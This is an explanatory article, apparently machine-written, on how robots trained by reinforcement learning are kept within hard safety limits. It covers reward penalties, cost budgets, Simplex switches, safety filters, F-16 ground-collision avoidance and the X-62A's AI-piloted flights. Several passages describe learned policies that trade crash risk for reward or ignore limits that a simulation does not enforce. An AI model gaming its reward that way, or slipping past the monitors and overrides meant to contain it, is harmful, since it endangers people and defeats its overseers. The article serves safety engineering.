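# Reward maximisation inside hard safety limits in deployed robots

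## How a robot's reward and its hard limits are combined

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts, a formula scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the controller to raise later scores. Engineers now use the method for walking robots, drones and high-altitude balloons. The controller is usually a neural network with too many parameters for anyone to check by hand. A deployed robot must also stay within limits, such as those on its speed, its height, the force it presses with or its distance from people, and a controller with an excellent score may still break them. Engineers therefore add fixed bounds on the controller's commands, filters that alter those commands, independent checks, and simpler controllers that can take over.

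The *reward* is the robot's score for one step, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole run. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all the runs the policy might produce. A *hard constraint* is a limit that the robot must keep however much reward it loses by doing so. Maximising reward does not by itself produce a hard constraint, and deducting points whenever the robot breaks a limit produces only a weaker kind of limit.

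### Why a penalty is not a hard constraint

Suppose a short cut through a loading bay earns a delivery robot 1 extra point but carries a 5% risk of a collision. If the penalty for a collision is 10 points, the short cut is worth 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average, so a policy that maximises reward takes it. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers the value to 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4, and the policy takes the longer route. But with the same penalty, a short cut that earns 1 point with a 0.5% risk is worth 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, so the policy takes it. Over a thousand such trips, the robot will have about five collisions and still earn more reward than if it had avoided the bay every time. The policy accepts any risk below the gain divided by the penalty, which is 1% here.

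The same arithmetic works backwards, from a penalty to the crash rate it tolerates. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied it to nine rewards from research papers on learned driving. They compared a car that stays parked with a car that sets off and crashes halfway, and seven of the nine rewards gave the crash the higher return. They then worked out, for each reward, how many kilometres per collision would make driving and staying parked score the same. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17, and the strictest would still approve a policy that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, which they did not think it fair to hold to road standards.)

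A policy crashes often early in training, and if the penalty for crashing is too large, the best behaviour it can find is to stand still. Knox and colleagues think designers can get round this by starting from a decent policy, or by raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves. In simulation, at least, a large penalty can work well. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) rewarded a simple vehicle for following a weaving path that swung 2.5 metres to either side, but forbade it to go more than 1.8 metres from the centre, so that the reward and the limit conflicted by design. They trained each method ten times and tested each resulting policy on 1,000 runs. With a low penalty, 1.8% of the runs stayed inside the limits. With a high one all of them did, but the vehicle drove timidly, with a typical sideways tracking error of 1.11 metres, about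 twice that of the best method that was also safe in every run. On a harder task, a quadrotor flying a loop under a 3-metre ceiling, the high penalty kept 99.9% of runs safe and the worst violation was 4 millimetres. However, nothing in the penalty itself guarantees similar results in situations that the tests left out.

### Why a limit on an average is not one either

A more careful formulation measures damage separately from reward. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, each step yields a reward and a cost, for instance 1 whenever the robot is inside a forbidden zone and 0 otherwise. If R and C are the totals over a run and E is the average over runs, the problem is to maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d, where d is the highest average cost allowed. Extra reward can no longer make up for an average cost above d.

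The bound still applies to an average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, so it satisfies a budget of 25, even though one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget. When they tested five standard algorithms on simulated tasks in which a robot steers among hazards, the worst tenth of runs had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average, so poor optimisation partly explains the result. One algorithm met the budget with an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of runs still averaged 139, and its policy had more or less stopped doing the task.

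Averages can hide violations in particular scenarios or at particular times. According to *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), a policy can meet an overall limit while often breaking it in a hard scenario, provided it never breaks it in easy ones. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that low costs early in a run can offset high costs later. A budget for total cost therefore does not, on its own, make any single action safe. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by converting the remaining budget into a new limit on each action as the robot runs.

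Many of the algorithms hold the average cost down by maximising E[R] − λ(E[C] − d), where λ is a weight that rises for as long as the average cost, E[C], exceeds the budget, d. At any moment in training, this is again a penalty, but with a weight that is set automatically. In Yun and colleagues' weaving-path task, a method of this kind kept 30% of runs inside the limits, and another standard algorithm for the constrained problem kept 64%.

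A limit on average cost can also limit the probability of an unsafe run, if the cost is chosen well. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers deployment on humanoid and aerial robots, considers a run of T + 1 moments and a tolerated risk δ. It assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) to each unsafe moment and −δ/(T + 1) to each safe one, and requires the average total cost to be zero or less. The total cost of a run is the number of unsafe moments minus δ, so the expected number of unsafe moments is at most δ, and so is the chance of even one. The result is exact when training counts later costs in full, and slightly loose when it discounts them. This is a much better guarantee than a budget, though with δ at 1% it still allows one run in a hundred to go wrong.

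### The safe set: a cart and a wall

To forbid a violation outright, the robot needs a rule about its current state that accounts for what could happen next. A robot that must not touch a wall may still be clear of it but moving too fast to stop in time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet broken any rule, although no driver or computer can now prevent the crash.

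The *safe set* is the collection of states from which the robot can still avoid every forbidden state. For the cart it follows from school physics. A cart moving at speed v that brakes with deceleration b travels v²/2b before it stops. If the brakes bite only after a delay t, the cart first covers another vt at full speed. It is therefore safe as long as

distance to the wall ≥ v²/2b + vt.

A robot moving at 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and braking at 4 metres per second squared, travels 0.2 metres during the delay and 0.5 metres while braking, for a total of 0.7 metres. At double the speed, the total is 2.4 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

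A limit that acts even slightly too late is of little use. If a designer forgets the delay before the brakes take effect and has the cart start braking 0.5 metres from the wall, the cart rolls 0.2 metres before it begins to slow. It then has only 0.3 metres left but needs 0.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 1.3 metres per second. The limit has to intervene while nothing is visibly wrong, which is also why such interventions often look unnecessary to people watching.

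The safe set depends on the robot's brakes, its delays and the controller that performs the rescue, as well as on the robot itself. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the same cart at the same speed needs 1.2 metres to stop. An engineer can write the boundary of the safe set as a formula for a cart, but often there is no usable formula for a machine with many joints or a complicated motion. Hobbs and colleagues describe the usual alternative, which is to choose a rescue manoeuvre in advance and simulate it from the current state. The state counts as safe if the simulated robot breaks no limit and ends in a condition it can maintain indefinitely, such as a standstill for a ground vehicle or a holding circle for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in flight.

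A better rescue manoeuvre enlarges the safe set and gives the reward-seeking policy more freedom to act. When Yun and colleagues replaced a hand-designed rescue controller with a trained one on the weaving path, the typical sideways error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 metres. Every run was safe with either controller.

### Simplex: a trusted controller behind an untrusted one

*Runtime assurance* means keeping a system safe by monitoring and overriding it in operation, without having proved its main controller safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as restricting a learned controller's authority. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Crenshaw (2008) traces to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety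 of one and gains the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot. They can still use the fast one if a small checker lets it only rearrange the items, confirms that the result is in order, and switches to the slow program when the result is wrong or late. The output is then correct whatever the fast program does. Robots are harder because often nobody can tell whether a given steering command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the command would leave the robot in a state from which a simple backup controller can recover it. If so, the robot carries out the command. His real example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated controller and a second one that uses the control laws of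 the older 747, proven over more than 25 years of service. The sophisticated controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the older laws can stabilise.

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a simple trusted controller and a switching rule. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) built one for a simulated rover that looks for a target among obstacles. The advanced controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and the trusted one starts by braking as hard as it can. Ten times a second, the switching rule simulates the network's next command one step ahead. If the nearest obstacle would then be closer than the braking distance plus a small clearance, the trusted controller takes over before the command reaches the wheels. At the rover's top speed of 0.8 metres per second, that limit is 0.41 metres.

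This approach suits neural networks because the safety argument does not depend on how the network works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the safety layer gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the check when they update the controller. The argument does depend on a model of the robot, and Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee no longer holds if the model differs greatly from the robot. Sha adds conditions on the software: faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple part, and the simple part must run on time and work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could occur.

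Simplex also reduces performance. Engineers rarely know the exact safe set, so they use a smaller one that they can prove safe, and the system switches earlier than it needs to. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main weakness of Simplex. Its method reduces the problem by computing regions for different driving conditions in advance and assembling the relevant ones as the robot moves. On a physical mobile robot, the system successfully shielded a learned controller, and the decision itself took only 0.028 milliseconds on average. Looking further ahead also makes a robot more cautious. *SOTER on ROS* (Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues, 2020) presents a software framework for Simplex-style robots and reports that a simulated drone kept further from the walls when it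 checked the next two points of its route instead of only the next one. An override when there is no danger is a *needless intervention*, which engineers also call a nuisance activation.

An alternative to switching is a *safety filter*, which passes safe commands through and changes unsafe ones as little as possible, commonly using inequalities known as control barrier functions. Hobbs and colleagues recommend filters as a cure for chatter, the rapid flipping between two controllers that wears out motors and jolts passengers. Jäger and colleagues, however, list chatter among the faults of filters, because small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can turn the constraint on and off. Both are probably right about the cases they have in mind. A filter avoids the jump between two quite different commands, but noisy measurements at the boundary can still make its output jitter.

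### Neural Simplex: giving control back, and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stays off after being overruled until a person turns it on again. A rover that brakes safely but never resumes can't do its job, so Phan and colleagues added a rule for returning control that is stricter than the rule for taking it away. Their rover returns control to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, about twice the distance at which the network is overruled at top speed. The gap between the two distances prevents constant switching between controllers.

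The researchers also retrained the network while the trusted controller was driving. The network kept proposing commands, which were not sent to the motors, and a simulator worked out where each would have led. The training algorithm gave a reward of −20,000 to any command that would have taken the rover past the point where the trusted controller could keep it safe, compared with 10,000 for reaching the target. The system switched to the trusted controller in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced some 71,000 of these training updates. The researchers then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, 100 runs reached a point where Simplex would have switched controllers. Afterwards 8 still did, which is a reason to keep the switch. The rover also reached its target in 970 runs, up from 865. The obstacles were the same in training and testing, which makes these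 results look somewhat better than they should.

In a companion experiment on a simulated pendulum, Phan and colleagues replaced each dangerous command with a safe one and trained the policy only on the replacements. When tested without the correction, that policy produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 runs, while a policy that had been penalised for its own dangerous commands produced none. Yun and colleagues found a similar dependence in their quadrotor, which was trained with a correcting layer. When they removed the layer, no runs were safe. When they instead trained without the layer and added it afterwards, every run was safe, but tracking was 41 to 45% worse. Training inside a limit helps a policy perform better within it, but the policy then depends on the limit.

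### Where a limit can sit

A limit that exists only *in training*, as a penalty or a cost budget, shapes the policy's behaviour, but nothing enforces it once the robot is running. A limit *around the policy*, such as a Simplex switch or a safety filter, checks each command during operation and can block it. A limit can also sit *beneath the policy*, in the lower-level software that turns its requests into motor currents. The simplest kind is a clamp, which changes any out-of-range command to the nearest permitted value. Clamps are dependable and need little computation, but they don't take account of the robot's surroundings, so a cart can hit a wall while every command is within range. More capable lower layers plan the robot's motion themselves and treat the policy's output as a request.

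Lastly, designers can put the limit *in separate hardware*, or in an isolated part of the same hardware, so that a crash or cyberattack in the complicated software cannot affect it. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) split one chip into two isolated halves to control a physical pendulum and a small rover. The neural network ran under Linux in one half. The other half held the monitor and the trusted controller, and also handled sensing and motor commands, so the network could not move anything without going through it. A late or dangerous output from the network could trigger a switch to the trusted controller. They note that two separate computers would also isolate the parts, but would add more size, weight and power consumption than some robots can accommodate.

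Isolation does not help when both halves use the same wrong measurement. If a sensor reports that a wall half a metre away is 3 metres away, the cart's braking rule will approve the next command, whichever chip the rule runs on. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicate components can fail from the same fault, and applies the Simplex idea to perception, where different algorithms or sensors are less likely to fail together.

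## F-16 fighters: automatic ground avoidance and learned dogfighting pilots

*Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports that three quarters of the pilots killed in F-16s flew a working aircraft into the ground. Many F-16s now carry a system that takes over for a few seconds to prevent such a crash. It protects a human pilot and contains no machine learning, but this kind of protection does not depend on who or what is flying. The Air Force has since let learned controllers fly a modified F-16 in mock combat, within that aircraft's own automatic limits.

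### How the aircraft recovers itself

Engineers call these accidents *controlled flight into terrain*. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) defines the term to also include crashes into water, trees and buildings, and crashes by disoriented pilots. Most earlier safety systems on fighters gave a warning and relied on the pilot to act. A pilot who has passed out cannot act, and a hard turn can make a pilot pass out by draining blood from the brain. AFRL, NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin therefore developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, which flies the recovery itself.

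An Air Force magazine article by Shapiro, *Point of Recovery*, and the manufacturer's own page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, describe the sequence:

1. A computer on board holds a digital map of the terrain and tracks the aircraft's position and altitude.
2. It keeps predicting the aircraft's path, taking account of how the aircraft performs, and compares that path with the map.
3. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot.
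4. If the pilot does nothing, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it gives control back. The pilot can also override it.

To recognise the last moment, the system needs to know how much height the recovery will use. For an aircraft with its wings already level, flying at a constant speed V with its nose at an angle θ below the horizon and pulling n g, the height lost before it levels out is

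(V²/g) × ln[(n − cos θ)/(n − 1)],

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 400 knots, in a 45-degree dive and with a 5-g pull, this comes to about 1,000 feet. In a 60-degree dive it is about 1,700 feet, and doubling the speed multiplies either figure by four, as it did the braking distance of the cart. Rolling upright first costs more, because in the 45-degree dive the aircraft sinks another 480 feet or so every second. (The formula is a simplification. A real aircraft changes speed in a dive and needs time to build up to 5 g.)

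Hobbs and colleagues describe in detail the best-known rescue, which took place over Arizona in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft went into a dive, falling from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at about 8,000, while the student's instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke during the manoeuvre and pulled harder. The instructor told Shapiro that nobody knew whether the student or the system had saved the aircraft until they watched the cockpit recording after the flight.

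### Why preventing crashes comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements, in order of priority, which Shapiro sets out:

1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose controlled flight, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or put either in danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation, and should act only when a ground collision would otherwise follow.
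3. *Prevent collisions.* It must automatically steer the aircraft away from the ground.

The requirements rank the system's main purpose, recovering the aircraft, last. Whitcomb and colleagues state that preventing nuisance interventions has a higher priority. One reason, which appears in the requirements, is that fighter pilots deliberately fly close to the ground and to each other, so an unexpected 5-g climb could spoil an attack or send the aircraft into its neighbour. The other reason is trust. Lyons, Ho and colleagues studied test pilots who had worked with Auto GCAS and found that their trust depended partly on its freedom from needless interventions, on whether the automatic manoeuvre resembled what they would have done themselves, and on training that let them see how reliable it was. Mark Skoog, one of the system's designers, co-authored that study. Pilots who are repeatedly pulled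 off course have good reason to override the system or switch it off, which would leave them without its protection.

The designers reconciled the second and third requirements through timing. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) explains that the system manoeuvres only after a human pilot would have done so. A pilot who is awake and has seen the ground will normally have pulled up by then, so the system is unlikely to intervene needlessly. Auto GCAS may wait only as long as the recovery still fits above the terrain. This limit distinguishes it from the test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, in which Uber had simply delayed braking to avoid false alarms.

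Waiting leaves little room for error, so the recovery has to work almost every time. According to Shapiro, AFRL's test programme had made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure by the autumn of 2010. If those pull-ups were independent, one can be about 95% confident that the failure rate under the same conditions is below 0.2%.

A related system shows how hard it is to prevent crashes without intervening needlessly. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested a version from a NASA autonomy project in over 60,000 simulated conditions, and it protected the aircraft in 98.5% of them. The researchers then ran it on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights. It would have intervened needlessly in over 30% of them, especially near airports, where aircraft descend towards the ground to land. Pilots would probably have soon switched off a system that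 interrupted them so often.

### Saves, and crashes it cannot prevent

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS in the autumn of 2014. By 2019 it had saved seven aircraft and eight pilots, according to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025). An AFRL article on the findings of the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety, which reported in December 2020, gives ten aircraft and 11 pilots. Two undated pages give higher totals. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's page lists 12 and 13. Each count has one more pilot than aircraft, presumably because one of the F-16s was a two-seater with two people aboard.

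AFRL also says the system can prevent 98% of controlled flights into terrain by F-16s. The counts of saves are not enough to confirm that figure, because they don't include how many F-16s hit the ground with the system on board. Pete Mapes, an Air Force doctor and pilot who reviewed the case for Auto GCAS in 2003, told Shapiro that the earlier accident study also "did not have denominators". Mapes obtained the flying hours, showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft came from slow reactions or incapacitated pilots, and helped revive the stalled programme. Still, the individual saves are well documented, some with cockpit video, and a dozen aircraft is a large number for a system that acts only when a crash is seconds away.

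Auto GCAS cannot prevent every crash. Hobbs and colleagues list conditions in which it must not activate, including the failure of a subsystem it depends on, in-flight refuelling, landing, flying too slowly, and flying with the nose too high relative to the airflow. In some of these, an automatic pull-up could itself cause a crash. The system also cannot avoid obstacles that are missing from its map, and it does not respond to other aircraft. To prevent mid-air collisions, the same developers built the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System and then combined it with Auto GCAS. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, told Defense News that pilots still have to keep track of the terrain themselves, with Auto GCAS only as a backup.

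### The same guard for a learned pilot

Auto GCAS checks the aircraft's path rather than the pilot's reasoning, so the map, the prediction and the 5-g climb would work the same way if a neural network were flying. Hobbs and colleagues therefore treat it as an example of runtime assurance for autonomous systems in general. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the relevant properties of neural networks directly.

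A human pilot already tries hard not to hit the ground, so Auto GCAS rarely has to act. But a policy trained to win a fight may gain by diving as low as it can, and could reach the system's limit on every flight unless its training also discourages that. Auto GCAS, which was designed for rare emergencies, would then intervene constantly. A learned pilot could also overstress the aircraft, leave the permitted airspace or fly into its opponent, and Auto GCAS checks for none of these.

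The first well-known contest between learned pilots and a human one needed no such guards because it took place in a simulator. The US military's research agency, DARPA, started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI for dogfights, in which fighters manoeuvre against each other within sight. In August 2020 its AlphaDogfight Trials set AI agents from different developers against each other in simulated F-16s. The winner then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, also in a simulator, in a contest that DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes.

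At that stage, Defense News reports, the developers had not trained the agents to follow the rules that keep a pilot from breaking the jet, or the training rules that govern mock combat. The agents learned by reward over simulated engagements that eventually numbered in the billions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. A reward for winning gives an agent no reason to protect a simulated airframe that cannot break, whereas the human pilot had spent a career learning habits that protect real aircraft and the people in them. The 5–0 result shows that an agent could outfly an expert in that simulation, but not how well it would fight within the limits of a real aircraft and a real training range.

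### The X-62A and its safety trips

DARPA and the Air Force needed a jet that an unproven AI could fly without much added risk. They used the X-62A, also called VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that has flown since 1992 and can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Engineers had run experimental flight software on it for decades, so it already had safeguards for when that software went wrong.

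The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, gives the fullest public description of this protection. *Safety trips*, which engineers first proved in the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The Air Force left the trips unchanged when it upgraded the aircraft for AI in 2022. Bill Gray, the Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, called a trip disconcerting and said things "look like they're going bad initially, but then they slowly get better." He also said every AI test so far had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

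The design is close to Simplex. The AI is the advanced controller, and the F-16's ordinary flight controls and a human are the trusted ones. The AI runs on added computers. In Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using* (2023), Chris Cotting, the school's research director, said that these are completely independent of the aircraft's own flight control system, and that the jet reverts to its normal controls if the AI leaves its "safety sandbox". *X-62A completes first successful VSS flight* (2022), from Calspan, which supplies the simulation software, confirms that the original flight control computer remains in place and that either the aircraft or the safety pilot can disconnect the test system. The safety pilot sits in the back seat and needs special training, which only three people had at the time of Cotting's interview.

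After an Auto GCAS recovery, the system returns control to the pilot it overrode. A safety trip on the X-62A instead transfers control from the AI to the person in the back seat, who is therefore part of the fallback. This transfer suits a test aircraft, because the engineers will want to know what went wrong before the AI flies again.

### What happened in the flights of 2022 and 2023

AI agents flew the X-62A for the first time in December 2022. The 412th Test Wing's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* reports 12 flights between 1 and 16 December, shared between a DARPA programme and an Air Force one. DARPA's agents dogfought simulated opponents, while the Air Force's fought simulated enemies beyond visual range. Both had to stay within the boundaries of the real airspace over Edwards Air Force Base in California. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns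 Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory developed DARPA's agents. DARPA reported no major problems but did find some differences between how the agents behaved in the air and in simulation.

The programme's manager, Ryan Hefron, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that before the live flights the developers also added the missing rules against breaking the aircraft. It is not clear from public accounts whether they used penalties in the reward, hard bounds on the agents' commands, or both. Either way, the agents now had limits in training as well as safety trips around them, which would still work if the training had failed.

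In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. Over two weeks the AI progressed from defensive manoeuvres to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, according to the Air Force's official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart.

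According to the official account, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. That pace would be very hard to sustain if engineers had to establish the safety of each new version from scratch, but the safety trips made this unnecessary. An official from the Air Force programme told the 412th Test Wing that the team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly it again within hours, without raising new airworthiness questions.

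Two pilots were aboard to watch the systems and switch between agents. Defense News reports that they never had to take over, and Kohler says that they did not use the safety switch during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but twenty-one flights are few, and a pilot does not need the switch if an automatic trip has already disconnected the AI. None of the official accounts or press reports gives the number of trips. A count would help to show how far the agents had learned to respect the limits and how far the aircraft was enforcing them.

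Hefron cited classification when Air & Space Forces Magazine asked about the results of the dogfights, and would not tell reporters how often the AI had won. The public record supports the claim that AI agents flew a real fighter through close combat manoeuvres without an accident or a pilot takeover, but not that they fought better than the human. Outsiders also cannot compare the unrestricted agent's 5–0 record with the results of the restricted agents. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of how much the limits reduce performance.

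Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024 (Hatch and Kozaitis, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*).

### Replacing the sudden switch with a gradual one

A safety trip ends the test manoeuvre, which is acceptable when trips are rare, but a fighter often has to fly at the edge of its limits. In September 2024, a year after the dogfights, the X-62A carried a filter called Guardrails that takes control gradually. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes five flights and 14 tests in which a human pilot tried to break the limits. Singletary heads 3Laws, which sells safety software for robots.

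Guardrails continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, from the aircraft's current state. The smallest margin that the aircraft would have during that manoeuvre is h, and h reaches zero when the turn would only just keep it within its limits. The filter then mixes two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh).

Far from any limit, h is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The constant β sets how late the filter begins to act. The backup supplies 5% of the command when βh is 3 and 37% when βh is 1. Many other safety filters solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the nearest safe command. Mixing the two commands needs less computation, which matters because an aircraft model is so complicated.

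In one test the researchers set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and the pilot tried to fly through both. The aircraft stayed between them, and the pilot always kept some control. The aircraft bobbed up and down near the limits as the pilot's commands and the filter's resistance alternated. A stronger filter would have smoothed this out, but the team chose to leave the pilot more authority. In another test the pilot flew towards a *geofence*, a boundary on the map that the aircraft must not cross. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it flew parallel to the fence, then held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll back towards the fence.

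The hardest tests combined a fence, a floor and a limit of 4 g, which can conflict because a tighter turn needs more g. In one test the filter banked the aircraft to 75 degrees, an angle at which a level turn takes 3.9 g. The aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor, but it exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced that limit only by clamping the command, and the real aircraft overshot the command in a way the simplified model did not include. Singletary and colleagues say that a margin below the limit or a better model would fix this. They still count all 14 tests as successes, which is fair for such a small excess at 4 g, but would not be if the aircraft's structure failed at 4 g.

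Guardrails also began to act rather far above the floor, so it intervenes more gently than Auto GCAS but sooner. Auto GCAS leaves the pilot alone until the last moment and then takes full control. This is probably better for a pilot who flies near the ground all day, since it almost never happens. Gradual intervention suits an agent that works at its limits for minutes at a time. Singletary and colleagues designed Guardrails for both AI and human pilots, but a human flew all of these tests.

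### From one test aircraft to standard F-16s

The Air Force is now giving the X-62A a new radar, more computing power and better data links. *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* (Kohler) cites the aircraft's 30 years of onboard safety protections as a reason to keep using it. During the upgrade, in April 2026, AI agents flew the aircraft to intercept a T-38 training jet, using live data from an infrared sensor. They completed 27 interceptions in eight flights (The Aviationist, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, 2026). A parallel series of flights tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). The Air Force has not said what those rules are or how they performed. By October it had more than 30 proposals for further experiments on the aircraft,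 up from the three it had planned for (InternetUA, *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань*, 2026).

In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16, with a pilot aboard, at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The jet is one of the aircraft that the Air Force is converting under a programme called VENOM. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *X-62 Variable-Stability In-Flight Test Aircraft* gives the total as six. The conversion leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA's announcement does not mention automatic safety trips like the X-62A's, so it is unclear what would disconnect the AI if the pilot were slow to react.

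In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described mock dogfights by AI as routine. DARPA will use the converted F-16s to develop agents that fight beyond visual range and in groups. In the July announcement, Valpiani, the outgoing DARPA programme manager, said that "many hard questions remain" about how far such agents can be trusted in combat. The Air Force also wants the technology for uncrewed aircraft that will accompany its fighters. These aircraft will have no safety pilot in the back seat, so their automatic guard will have to complete the recovery itself, as Auto GCAS does for an unconscious pilot.

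## Stratospheric balloons: a learned navigator inside a rule-based safety layer

Loon, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, used high-altitude balloons to provide internet access where coverage was poor. In 2019 it began testing a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to steer them, and it later used the network in normal operations. Candido, Loon's chief technology officer, wrote in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that this was, as far as Loon knew, the first use of reinforcement learning in a production aerospace system. The balloons typically stayed up for hundreds of days with nobody aboard, so software had to keep them within their limits.

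### Steering by changing height

A Loon balloon can rise, sink or hold its height, but only the wind moves it sideways. Winds at different heights blow in different directions, so a controller can steer by choosing a height. Its task, called *station-keeping*, is to keep the balloon within 50 km of a point on the ground, measured horizontally.

The documentation of the Balloon Learning Environment, Google's simulator of these balloons, explains how they change height. Each balloon holds a lifting gas and, separately, air that serves as ballast. Pumping in more air makes the balloon sink, and letting air out makes it rise. Rising takes almost no energy, while sinking drains the battery. Solar panels recharge the battery by day, but at night the communications equipment draws on it continuously, so a balloon that keeps using its pump may run out of power.

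Greaves and Castro (2022) report in *The Balloon Learning Environment* that learned controllers ease this problem by lowering the balloon in the afternoon, when solar power can run the pump. The balloon then starts the night with room to climb, which uses almost no power.

Planning a route is hard because there are so many possible sequences of actions and because the winds are uncertain. A controller that picks one of three actions every three minutes makes 960 decisions in two days, which gives 3^960 possible sequences, a number with 459 digits. The controller has a wind forecast for every height but can measure the wind only where the balloon is.

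### The navigator and its reward

Loon trained its network on tens of millions of hours of simulated flight, using a method called *distributional Q-learning*. In ordinary Q-learning, the network estimates the return that will follow each action in the current state, written Q(s, a). After each simulated step, the training algorithm moves that estimate towards

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward for the step, s′ is the state the balloon has reached, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The distributional version estimates the whole range of returns that might follow an action, as well as their average. In its standard form, though, the policy still picks the action with the best average, so it does not give extra weight to a small chance of disaster.

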